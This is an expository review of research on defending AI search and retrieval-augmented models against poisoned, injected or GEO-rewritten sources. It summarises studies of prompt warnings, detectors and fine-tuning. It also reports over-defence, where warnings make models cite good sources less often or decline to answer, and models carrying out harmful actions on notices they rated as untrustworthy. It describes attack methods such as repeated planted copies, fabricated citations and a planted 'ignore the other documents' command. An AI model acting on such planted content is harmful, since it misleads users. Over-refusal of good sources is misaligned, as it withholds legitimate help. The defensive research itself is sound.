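# Written guidance on source use as a defence for retrieval-augmented language models

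## How does a language model use retrieved sources, and how can they be manipulated?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for a question and places them in a language model's prompt, and the model answers from them. AI search engines work this way, as do company chatbots that answer from internal files and "deep-research" agents that run many searches before writing a report. RAG lets a model use facts newer than its training data and cite their sources. But anyone who can write or edit a document that the search system is likely to fetch has some influence over the answer. Writing or altering a document for that purpose is called source manipulation.

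Some defenders retrain the model to resist bad documents. Others leave the model unchanged and give it written guidance on which sources to trust and how to use them. The guidance may be a fixed warning in every prompt, or a library of rules that a defender derives from earlier successes and failures, as in Training-Free Shield Generation, a method from September 2026. What such guidance can achieve depends on where it enters the pipeline and what is wrong with the document.

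### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks an AI search engine which filter jugs remove lead from tap water. In the standard design, which Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, set out before surveying attacks and defences, an encoder *E* turns the question *q* and every document *D*ᵢ in a collection 𝒟 into vectors. The retriever *R* returns the *k* documents that score highest on a similarity measure σ:

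$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

The language model *F* then produces the answer *y* from the question, the retrieved documents and an instruction prompt *P*:

$$y = F(q,\,R(q,\mathcal{D}),\,P)$$

AI search engines usually add a reranker, a smaller model that ranks the retrieved documents to determine which ones the answering model reads. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested defences on such a pipeline in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*. A web search supplied ten pages for each question, the reranker passed on the best five, and the model wrote an answer, with instructions to include a citation after every sentence. A page about filter jugs would have to pass both selections and then compete with four other pages for a citation. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) lists retrieval, ranking, context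 selection and answer generation as separate stages where a page can gain or lose visibility.

Whether a manipulated page gets cited depends heavily on the selection step before the prompt. In each of their 616 test cases, Li and colleagues replaced one of the ten pages with a version rewritten to attract citations. The reranker selected that page as one of the final five in 345 cases, or 56%. With no defence in place, the five models in the study cited it in 50.32% of all cases on average, so a rewritten page that reached the prompt had roughly a 90% chance of being cited. The page would probably have received some of those citations without the rewriting, since it was already a relevant search result.

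### Where a defender can act

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works that appeared up to April 2026 and divides the path from source to answer into six stages: outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, generation, and handling of the finished answer. Defenders can intervene at the same points where attackers enter, but research is lopsided. Of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 start with content planted in the collection, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers start there. A company can vet its own files before indexing them, but the operator of an AI search engine cannot vet the web, so it has to choose more carefully among retrieved pages or change how the model uses them.

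In the formula, such an operator controls *R* and *P* but often not *F*. Many operators reach their model only through a commercial interface, with no access to its weights, and the provider may replace the model at short notice. Li and colleagues say they left the answering model unchanged for these two reasons. Even if a provider lets customers retrain a model, an operator who has trained one version to resist manipulation may have to repeat the work for the next.

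The target model is the model that writes the answer and that the defence protects. It is frozen if the defence does not change its weights. A training-free defence changes what the target model reads or what happens around it, but not its weights. Such a defence can still involve training something smaller alongside the target model, as Li and colleagues do with a reranker. Written guidance goes into *P*. Its main overhead at answering time is the extra text, and an operator can inspect the guidance, edit it and try it on another model. However, it acts late, when the bad page may already be next to it in the prompt.

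### Four kinds of bad source

A search on the question about lead might return a page from a shop that sells filter jugs. The page could be bad in four ways, and each gives a defender different evidence to use.

In one version the page claims that a jug removes lead when it does not. Planting false statements for a model to repeat is called poisoning. The clue is that an independent test among the other retrieved pages would contradict the shop. That clue weakens as planted pages replace genuine ones in the results. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran 100 questions from HotpotQA, a standard question-answering test, through a pipeline that gave Llama-3-8B five passages at a time. The attacker's chosen answer appeared in 17 responses with no planted passages, in 60 with one per question, and in 96 with five. Odd wording is no longer a dependable clue either. Xu and colleagues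 note that recent poisoned text is fluent and fits its surroundings, while many defences still look for text that stands out.

Poisoning happens outside the laboratory. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, from September 2026, describes scammers who planted false customer-service numbers where AI search tools would find them. Callers reached a professional-sounding call centre that charged far more than the official rates. The researchers who found the scam detected active campaigns against 374 brands. Google classed such reports as outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed the one it received as not reproducible. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) recounts a more harmless case, in which a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Planting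 does not always work, though. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports on an experiment in which four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried failed to take hold.

The shop's page might instead describe its jugs accurately but contain a passage, perhaps invisible to human readers, instructing the model to recommend the shop. This is prompt injection, and it is called indirect because the instruction arrives in a document rather than from the user. A command in a page that should contain only information is a fairly distinct clue for the defender, but harmless pages contain commands too. The defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, and most of these false alarms came from legitimate text with instruction-like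 language, such as technical documentation.

A third possibility is that everything on the page is true, nothing is hidden, and the shop has rewritten the text so that the model will cite it ahead of the independent test. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the rewriting of web pages so that AI search systems cite them more, much as search engine optimisation aims to raise a page's place in a list of links. Malicious GEO does this to steer answers. Fact-checking and searching for commands won't detect such a page. The only remaining sign is a style that makes the model more likely to cite it, and good pages often share that style. Li and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It flagged 15 of the 616 rewritten pages and 252 of the 5,544 good ones, so a good page was nearly twice as likely to be flagged. Zhang, Triedman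 and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found the same problem with text that they added to forum posts in a simulation. Snippets with the planted text read more fluently than genuine ones, so a filter against strange wording would tend to remove genuine posts instead.

It is debatable whether this third version is an attack. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation work by the same mechanism and differ in intent, which a defender cannot observe. They built their test set by having GEO tools rewrite an ordinary page from the search results with its facts intact, so a "successful attack" in their figures can be a citation of a true and relevant page. The harm comes from displacing other sources. If the shop's account pushes the independent test out of the answer, the reader gets the seller's emphasis even though no sentence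 is false. A defender who counts that as harm has to penalise presentation, which will also penalise some honest publishers with polished pages.

Finally, the shop may have neglected the page for nine years, during which the maker changed the filter cartridge. The answer is then wrong even though nobody is attacking the model. The clues are ordinary signs of poor quality, such as an old date or a claim not supported by a test. The best-known case of this kind is the advice from Google's AI Overviews to put glue in pizza sauce, which came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, as Zhang and colleagues recall.

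Blocking whole classes of site would keep out some of these pages. Zhang and colleagues found that platforms where users supply the content, such as Reddit and YouTube, accounted for 17 to 23% of the pages that three open deep-research agents retrieved. When they blocked eight such platforms for one agent, the average quality score of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score is not very sensitive to where information comes from, and that blocking removes real community expertise along with the planted text.

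Real campaigns can combine these types. The scammers in the Globes report used GEO techniques to get their false phone numbers picked up, so the page was both well presented and untrue.

### Counting both errors

A defence can go wrong by letting the model use a bad source or by making it reject a good one. Over-defence is the second error: rejecting good sources or legitimate requests because they resemble an attack. Studies of defences have mostly measured the first, through the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its aim. Each study decides for itself what that aim is. For Li and colleagues it is a citation of the manipulated page, so in their study

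$$\mathrm{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{answers that cite the manipulated page}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

A model that cites nothing scores a perfect zero, and so does one that declines to answer.

To catch this, Li and colleagues also report benign evidence retention (BER). It takes the citations of good sources under a defence *m* as a percentage of those in answers that the undefended system gives when every page is clean:

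$$\mathrm{BER}(m) = 100\,\frac{\sum_i b_i^{(m)}}{\sum_i b_i^{(\mathrm{clean})}}$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the number of good pages that the answer to case *i* cites. The model that cites nothing now scores zero on this measure too, where zero is the worst score.

The natural benchmark for BER is below 100%, since the average over the five models was 87.80% with no defence. By a rough calculation, lost places in the retrieved results account for most of the gap. The manipulated page took one of the five places in 56% of cases, which removes about 11% of the good evidence before the model reads anything. BER can also exceed 100% when a defended model cites more good pages than it did in the clean condition. It counts citations and does not measure whether the answer improved. Because it adds up citations over all questions, many citations on some questions can hide a complete loss of evidence on others.

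In the same study, a fixed warning about manipulative sources lowered GPT-5.5's ASR from 45.45% to 36.36% and its BER from 89.66% to 71.67%, a relative drop of about one fifth in each. On these figures, the warning made the model cite good and bad pages alike less often, with no sign that it helped the model tell them apart. The two figures should be read together because the drop in ASR alone would look like modest protection.

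In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences and found that 12 report no false-positive rate (the share of good documents wrongly flagged) at the setting the defence actually uses. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an earlier test of AI agents in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's score on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5% with no attack under way. Most questions to a search engine probably involve no attacker, so its users would encounter that kind of loss far more often than an attack.

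Attack success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent cited the page with the planted text in 60.6% of runs and named the product it promoted in 30.7%, so the success rate roughly doubles if a citation alone counts as success. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the answer endorses the content, meaning that it passes the content on as a recommendation rather than just citing it. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking defences by headline rates from separate papers, because the attackers in those papers also have different access and budgets.

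Dahal and Xiong propose running every question four times, with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They then count the answers that the defence rescued and subtract those that it newly spoiled. They tried this on their own adaptation of TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious documents and then resolves conflicts between the rest and what the model learned in training. With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, simple text matching found that the attacker's answer disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others, for no net gain. When the researchers read these 40 responses, they confirmed 16 of the rescues but only 6 of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. A language model acting as judge found that 11 of 100 responses endorsed the false answer with the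 defence, compared with 35 without it. But on 200 clean questions, the same judge could not decide whether the answer was correct in 147 cases with the defence, compared with 80 without it, so part of the apparent protection may come from answers too vague to endorse anything.

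## What makes a model prefer one source over another?

If the shop's page and the independent test disagree about whether a jug removes lead, a model that gives a plain answer has to follow one of them. Written guidance is meant to change that choice, so a defender needs to know which source the model would choose without it. Researchers have studied this by giving models conflicting claims from named sources in controlled experiments. They have also measured which pages AI search engines cite, and the two kinds of result don't fully agree.

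### The name on the document

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) set out to isolate the effect of a source's name on which document a model prefers. Starting from 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, they made 7,440 pairs of tables that conflicted in a single detail. One table might give Sarah Kim's birth as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. No model could have learned the answer in training, both dates were plausible, and the table format removed differences in style. The researchers attributed each table to a made-up government office, newspaper, private person or social media user, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights or @GrantedMortal7505. They then asked 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to choose between the two versions.

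Their measure compares the same question with and without the names. Let *C* be the prompt with tables A and B and no sources, and *C*′ the same prompt with a source on each table. *P*(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer, as a share of the total for A and B. The source preference is then

$$SP = P(A\mid C') - P(A\mid C)$$

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source, and 0.72 when the 1986 table comes from the registry and the other from a social media user. The score is 0.12, or 12 points in the registry's favour. The initial 0.60 may only reflect a habit of choosing whichever table comes first, which many of the models had, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. If the registry's date rose from 0.40 to 0.48 when its table came second, the average would be 10 points. A "preference"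 here is a shift in probability, so a model can prefer one source and still choose the other source's answer most of the time.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. When both tables had sources, the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last, and 11 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or relabelled the answers. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. These figures were invented and appeared beside a name, so stating a large readership on a page might have the same effect. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

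Nothing in the prompt showed which date was right, so declining to answer was arguably the best response. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13% with sources present. The other four gave it between 40% and 56%.

Asking a model which sources it trusts does not always reveal which ones it prefers when they conflict. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them a conflict to resolve, across 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated judgment matched the observed preference but was stronger. In 38, it significantly contradicted that preference. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured younger people when resolving conflicts but older people when asked whom to trust. Guidance based on the stated judgments would therefore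 have corrected the wrong preference in about a fifth of cases.

### Repetition beats reputation

The ranking turned out to be easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a version from social media and strengthened the social media side in three ways. They compared the average preference score with and without the extra support:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in score (points) | Version favoured |
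|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.90 | Social media, in all models |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.04 | Social media, in all models |
| One copy, with two users named above it | 6.17 | Government |

Adding a second source made little difference unless the text was also repeated, and a second copy from the same source worked almost as well as one from a new source. The models were responding to repetition much more than to the number of sources. They could also prefer repeated copies with no source to a single table with a named one. This may help explain why planting more passages was so effective in Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, though those passages also crowded out genuine ones. For an attacker, posting the same claim several times is much easier than acquiring the standing of a government office.

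### Telling the model or retraining it

Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one was an instruction to identify which sources support each answer and assess their credibility before deciding, which ended with "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." It moved the models back towards their original preferences. In some model families it reduced the influence of one user's repeated table more than that of two users who agreed, which is desirable because agreement is better evidence than repetition. But it restored the original ranking only in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest Llama model tested. A version without the sentence about repetition had a similar but slightly weaker effect, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the general advice to consider credibility.

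The other remedy was fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes a model's weights. The researchers took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and trained a copy, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_U)\big) + (1-\lambda)\,D_{KL}\big(f_t(C'_U)\,\|\,f_s(C'_R)\big)$$

where *f*ₜ and *f*ₛ are the answer probabilities of teacher and student, *C*′ᵤ is a prompt without repetition, *C*′ᵣ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and *D*ₖₗ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour close to the teacher's. The second, which had four times the weight, trains it to answer the repeated version as the teacher answers the plain one.

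The training examples used only newspapers and private persons as sources, while the test used governments and social media users. When a government table conflicted with one that had no source, repetition changed the original model's score by 45.9 points and the new model's by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, so the new model kept 72.5% of it. When the conflicting table came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

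The 79.2% result comes from fine-tuning and the credibility instruction together, on one small model, so fine-tuning's large apparent advantage over the instruction isn't a like-for-like comparison. Operators who can't retrain their model can't use the method. Fine-tuning also trains the model to copy the teacher's existing ranking, whether or not that ranking is sensible.

The researchers concede that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple setting. On the web, however, copies differ in wording, and some repetition is independent confirmation that the model should count. The results also come from forced choices with no written reasoning, made by models from 2024 and 2025 that are much weaker than current commercial ones, so the size of the effects may not carry over.

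Instructions about sources can also have side effects. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models real claims to check and labelled each piece of evidence as high or low trust. They then swapped the labels and left the text and source names unchanged. In Qwen3 models, the swap changed between 4% and 23% of confident verdicts. The researchers then added a rule to the prompt that the evidence should decide the verdict and the labels should affect only the model's confidence and its decision to search further. With this instruction, the swap changed verdicts more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. For one model, the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%, and 18.6 of those 20 percentage points were switches to or from "not enough information".

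That result is less bad than it sounds, because the same prompt also advised the model to search further when it had only low-trust evidence, and declining to give a verdict is a reasonable interpretation of that advice. An operator would still notice the extra refusals, especially where the labels are wrong. Fixed warnings, which are usually shorter and vaguer than this prompt, raise the same problem.

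### What earns a citation in AI search

Web pages differ in much more than the publisher's name, and publishers have an interest in knowing which differences affect a model's preference. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced generative engine optimisation in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each question, they took the top five Google results, rewrote one at random and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. They measured the page's visibility as its share of the answer's words, with more weight on early sentences. Five equally visible pages would score 20% each.

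In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) later repeated these rewrites on the same benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers. They added their own method, AutoGEO, which learns rewriting rules from data. The table gives the rewritten page's visibility in both studies.

| Rewrite | GPT-3.5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (%) |
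|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| Added citations | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| More fluent prose | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| AutoGEO's learned rules | not tested | 34.9 |

In both studies, quotations and fluent prose helped, but keyword stuffing, an old search engine optimisation trick, failed. Statistics helped a lot with GPT-3.5 and hardly at all with Gemini on this benchmark, although they did help on another set of questions. The studies may have used different models to do the rewriting, so the difference may not come from the model that answered. Either way, a defender can't assume that the same features will persuade every target model.

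AutoGEO derives its rules from past answers. For each question, it picks the two pages whose visibility differed most. A language model explains why the more visible page did better and turns the explanation into general rules. Another model merges the rules from thousands of pairs and removes references to particular questions. Like ordinary editorial advice, the final rules call for putting the conclusion first, covering the topic fully, citing credible sources for factual claims, giving specific evidence, keeping a neutral tone and acknowledging other views.

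Rewriting a page to follow these rules raised its visibility on research questions from 20.2% to 43.8% with Gemini, from 19.5% to 35.5% with a GPT model and from 20.2% to 30.5% with a Claude model. With Gemini, the rules also raised visibility more than a planted command to ignore the other documents, which reached 31.2%.

The gains are large, but the rules are weaker evidence about what the models respond to. Wu and colleagues suggested in their prompt that the explaining model consider directness, completeness, structure, specificity and conciseness, and the final rules contain most of these. The same Gemini models wrote the explanations for all three answering models, which may account for part of the 79 to 84% overlap between the answering models' rule sets. The rules for shopping questions and general ones overlapped by only 35 to 40%, so what works for a page about filter jugs may differ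 from what works for one about history.

Both experiments gave the model the page. On the open web a page has to be found first, and Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that this step matters far more than the page's own properties. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days and compared pages within the same website, so that a site's fame would not make its page layout look effective. Pages with question-and-answer blocks had 18.1% more citations in comparisons across websites, but no advantage within a website. Headings, lists and tables made no difference either. Only pages whose title or paragraphs closely matched the questions people asked had a robust advantage. Page properties explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained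 32%.

These are associations from two markets, and they don't rule out an effect of presentation once a page is in the prompt. Chen and Koudas's controlled experiments found two other influences at that stage. Changing the order of the sources altered the models' choices, and brand names changed ChatGPT's rankings of products with identical facts. An unknown shop with an accurate page may therefore be at a disadvantage to a famous brand for reasons unrelated to evidence.

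### Why user posts get in

Schuster and colleagues found social media users near the bottom of the ranking, yet AI search relies heavily on what they write. In a May 2026 study of deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues counted the citations in reports on 176 questions. Platforms for user-generated content supplied 17 to 19% of the citations from three open agents and 12.1% of those from Gemini Deep Research, but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations. The researchers could not see whether OpenAI's agent avoided these pages when searching, when choosing sources or only when citing them. They also picked topics where people tend to ask strangers for advice, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a restaurant, so the shares would probably be lower for questions in general.

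Zhang and colleagues found that agents kept retrieving the same few pages for different questions. For each open agent, at least ten of the 11 question topics had a user-written page that the agent retrieved for several questions. One YouTube video turned up for 11 questions about comparing products. Rewording a question, or having an agent run many searches, therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

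A source's low ranking matters only when the prompt also contains a better source that disagrees with it. If a search for advice on cancelling a contract returns mostly forum threads, there may be no government table to prefer. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined how easily newcomers can post on frequently cited sites. Across ten AI search platforms, the 20 most cited domains accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of each platform's citations. Of 22 publishing sites linked to widely cited domains, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

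Where a text appears can also matter more than how often it appears. On obscure topics with little competition, one article on a favoured site had more effect on citations than 20 matching posts on less favoured ones. Forty posts on the researchers' own WordPress site received no citations within a week. These results are consistent with the findings on repetition, because copies can sway a model only after the search system has retrieved them.

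### Good pages have these features too

Most of the features that make a model more likely to cite a page are also signs of quality. A rule against these features would therefore penalise an independent test of filter jugs as well as a shop's page about them, and a rule favouring them would reward the shop for hiring a good rewriter.

The signs of quality are easy to imitate. One of Aggarwal and colleagues' sample rewrites attributes a claim about Swiss chocolate to a survey by an "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. Another adds an unsourced "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots to a sentence that had no figure, and visibility rose by 65.5%. A rule that favours pages with citations and numbers would favour both. A more useful rule would tell the model to check whether the cited survey exists and supports the claim, but a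 model can't always do that from the documents in its prompt.

It is also unclear whether a defender should always keep rewritten pages out. In Wu and colleagues' tests on research questions, Gemini's answers scored slightly higher for clarity, insight and citation accuracy when one page followed the learned rules. The Claude model's answers also scored higher for clarity and insight, but their citation accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.0%.

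## How much does a fixed written warning help?

A fixed warning is the easiest form of written guidance to add, but results so far are mixed. Schuster and colleagues' credibility instruction partly restored their models' preference for better sources, while the fixed warning in Li and colleagues' study made GPT-5.5 cite both good and bad pages less often. Larger tests with planted pages and false notices give a better idea of how much harm a warning prevents and whether it improves a model's judgement or only makes the model more reluctant.

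### A reminder and a detector

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 300 harmless questions, such as which antivirus program protects best against ransomware. For each question, a language model wrote one unreliable page, which the researchers added to the end of the real Google results. The pages contained product promotion, misinformation, bias, harmful advice or planted instructions. An attack succeeded if the answer showed a specific bad outcome, such as recommending the promoted product.

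The researchers used three search set-ups. In the first and simplest, the system searched for the user's exact words and put the top results in the prompt. In the second, the model could run up to three searches of its own. In the third, which they tried with five of the models, a deep-research agent split the question into parts and searched in rounds. GPT-4.1-mini's attack success rate was 90.5% in the first set-up, 77.8% in the second and 57.4% in the third. GPT-5's rates were 18.4% in the first and 5.0% in the second. The planted page appeared only in the first search, so a model that kept searching could find evidence against it.

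These rates are high partly because Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if the planted page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B. The rates therefore measure how models handle pages already known to mislead a model, and don't show how often AI search goes wrong in practice.

The researchers then tested two defences in the simplest set-up. The first was a reminder in the prompt that search results may be unreliable and that the model should review them critically, which they found largely ineffective. The second was a detector that used GPT-4.1-mini to read the results first and remove those it judged unreliable. This roughly halved the attack success rate, although the detector caught only 44.2% of the planted pages (its recall). If the remaining pages misled the model as often as before, the success rate should fall by about 44%, which is close to the observed drop.

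GPT-4.1-mini could identify some pages as unreliable when that was its only task, but it relied on such pages when answering a user's question, even with the reminder. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. But the detector missed 56% of the planted pages, which limits how much this gap can explain. For those pages, the model had shown no knowledge that a reminder could prompt it to use. The detector might have caught more if its instructions had not required clear evidence before removing a page. However, the planted pages were fairly easy to spot, and the researchers expect stealthier ones to do more damage.

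### A longer warning and newer models

GPT-4.1-mini dates from April 2025, and the reminder was short. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller warning on ten newer models. The researchers invented 154 brands of sunscreen, power banks and other consumer products, and planted pages promoting them among 72,039 real ones. The models could search and open pages before answering 120 questions about what to buy or whether a claim was true. The warning told the models to be wary of unfamiliar brands, check important claims against independent sources, look out for sources that only seem independent, and admit uncertainty when the evidence was weak.

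The planted pages came in three versions. The first made a plain promotional claim, the second worked the claim into a plausible guide or review, and the third added apparent corroboration, such as ratings and certificates spread over several pages. The table gives the fooled rate, the percentage of runs in which a model that had seen a fake brand endorsed it. The averages are unweighted means of the ten models' published rates.

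| Model | Plain claim, without → with warning | Guide or review, without → with warning | Apparent corroboration, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 24.2 | 35.9 → 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 → 17.2 | 38.6 → 19.6 | 51.6 → 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3 → 33.3 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4 → 54.7 | 63.8 → 51.7 | 65.1 → 46.8 |
| Average of all ten | 43.4 → 28.6 | 48.0 → 36.2 | 51.0 → 38.8 |

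Across all three versions, the warning prevented about a quarter of the failures. This reduction is useful, but it varied greatly between models given the same text. An operator who tested the warning on Kimi-K3 and then switched to GPT-5.6-sol would lose nearly all of the benefit.

The warning did make the models check more often, in 17% of runs compared with about 2% without it. Bi and colleagues counted a check when a model searched for independent evidence about the fake brand and then opened a genuine page it had not seen before. A model made such a check after visibly accepting the false claim in only 23 of the warned runs, and it dropped the brand in 17 of those. The main problem therefore seems to be that checks remain rare, although the researchers conclude that warnings rarely turn verification into recovery.

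The warning had moderate drawbacks. Warned models used 24.5% more tokens on average, and when planted pages were present, a GPT-5.5 judge scored all ten models as slightly less useful with the warning than without it. With clean search results, the average usefulness score was 1.42 out of 2 both with and without the warning. This is good news for operators, because search results are presumably clean most of the time, although small losses might not show up on a three-point scale.

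### Knowing and acting

With the warning, GPT-5.6-sol's score for recognising unreliable evidence rose from 1.09 to 1.55 out of 2, but the model endorsed fake brands about as often as before. Failing to notice the problem therefore doesn't fully explain why it kept endorsing them.

Other researchers have found the same gap in different settings. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), models correctly answered more than 98.4% of abstract questions about risks and identified the risk in a record of a specific situation 78.2% of the time, but passed only 13.3% of tests in which they had to act in the same situations. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), deep-research agents could still adopt the false conclusions of planted documents in their reports, even though language models had consistently classified all of those documents as misleading.

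Recognising a problem helps somewhat. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), models acted more safely when their written reasoning assessed the risk, although about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even then. Dong and colleagues examined 842 summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning and found that the attack succeeded in 15% of trials when the model discussed the credibility of its sources and in 35% when it did not. Some of that difference may exist because an obviously bad page is easier both to discuss and to reject.

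A model can also flag a source as suspect and still repeat its bad information. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a user asks which energy bar has the best ratio of protein to sugar. GPT-5 named the brand from the planted page and then noted that the page read like promotional content, so a hurried reader would take the brand name and miss the caveat.

### Acting on notices that the model distrusts

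*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of warnings against this gap. It used 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 sought login details or payments, and 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed deadline or location. A model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for submitting forms, making payments, sending messages and adding calendar events. An action counted as harmful only if the tool call was complete and contained the damaging details.

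This goes further than answering from documents, because the user requests a specific action. One advantage is that the researchers could compare what a model did with how it rated the same document.

They tested a 44-word forewarning that urgent deadlines, account checks and fees are common pretexts for fraud. It advised verifying any such claim through an independent official channel before acting. They also tested two "prebunks", a technique from psychological research on misinformation that shows people a weakened example of a false claim and explains what is wrong with it. One prebunk took its example from text written like a news report, and the other from notices that addressed the reader directly, as the attacks did. The table gives the percentage of false notices each model acted on.

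| Model | No rating, no defence | Rating only | Rating + forewarning | Rating + report prebunk | Rating + direct prebunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 53 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 52 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, by 8 to 21 percentage points compared with an unrelated message. Neither prebunk beat it in any model, although both were more than four times as long. An earlier, smaller experiment by the same researchers, with 20 false claims, had less uniform results. A short worked example reduced Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions to 23%, compared with 44% for the forewarning alone. It made almost no difference in Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than the forewarning,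 with 32% harmful actions compared with 20%. Examples can evidently help, but an example that works for one model may not work for another.

Low ratings gave little protection. When the rating question was the only defence, the models still acted on many of the notices they had rated 3 or lower: 27% for Gemini, 63% for Llama, 67% for the larger Gemma model, 73% for the smaller Gemma model, and 99% for Qwen.

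The models took harmful actions partly because they were obeying the user. In a follow-up experiment, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. Genuine actions fell by a similar proportion, so the models were less active in general. Making the notices less credible had much less effect. When the researchers added spelling mistakes, generic greetings and other signs of a scam, the average credibility rating fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

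The kind of action also mattered. Gemini refused all 79 requests involving login details or payments but acted on 48% of the logistics notices, even though it gave those notices an average credibility of only 1.70. Models may have learned to treat a request for a password as dangerous whatever its source, without learning to check a change of venue when the source is dubious.

### The effect of asking for a rating

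The first two columns of figures in the table differ only in whether the researchers asked the model to rate the notice. Leaving out this request increased harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, about as much as many warnings prevent. The increase was 27 points for notices about login details and payments and 7 points for those about logistics.

Asking a model to assess a source before it acts may also reduce harmful actions with less effect on genuine requests than telling it to be careful. Kanaan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 204 real scam messages and fact-checked claims, and on 203 genuine requests. Asking for a rating first reduced harmful actions from 92.2% to 77.5% in Llama and from 93.6% to 86.8% in Gemma. Both models completed 97.5% of the genuine requests with or without the question. These results come from single runs of two small models.

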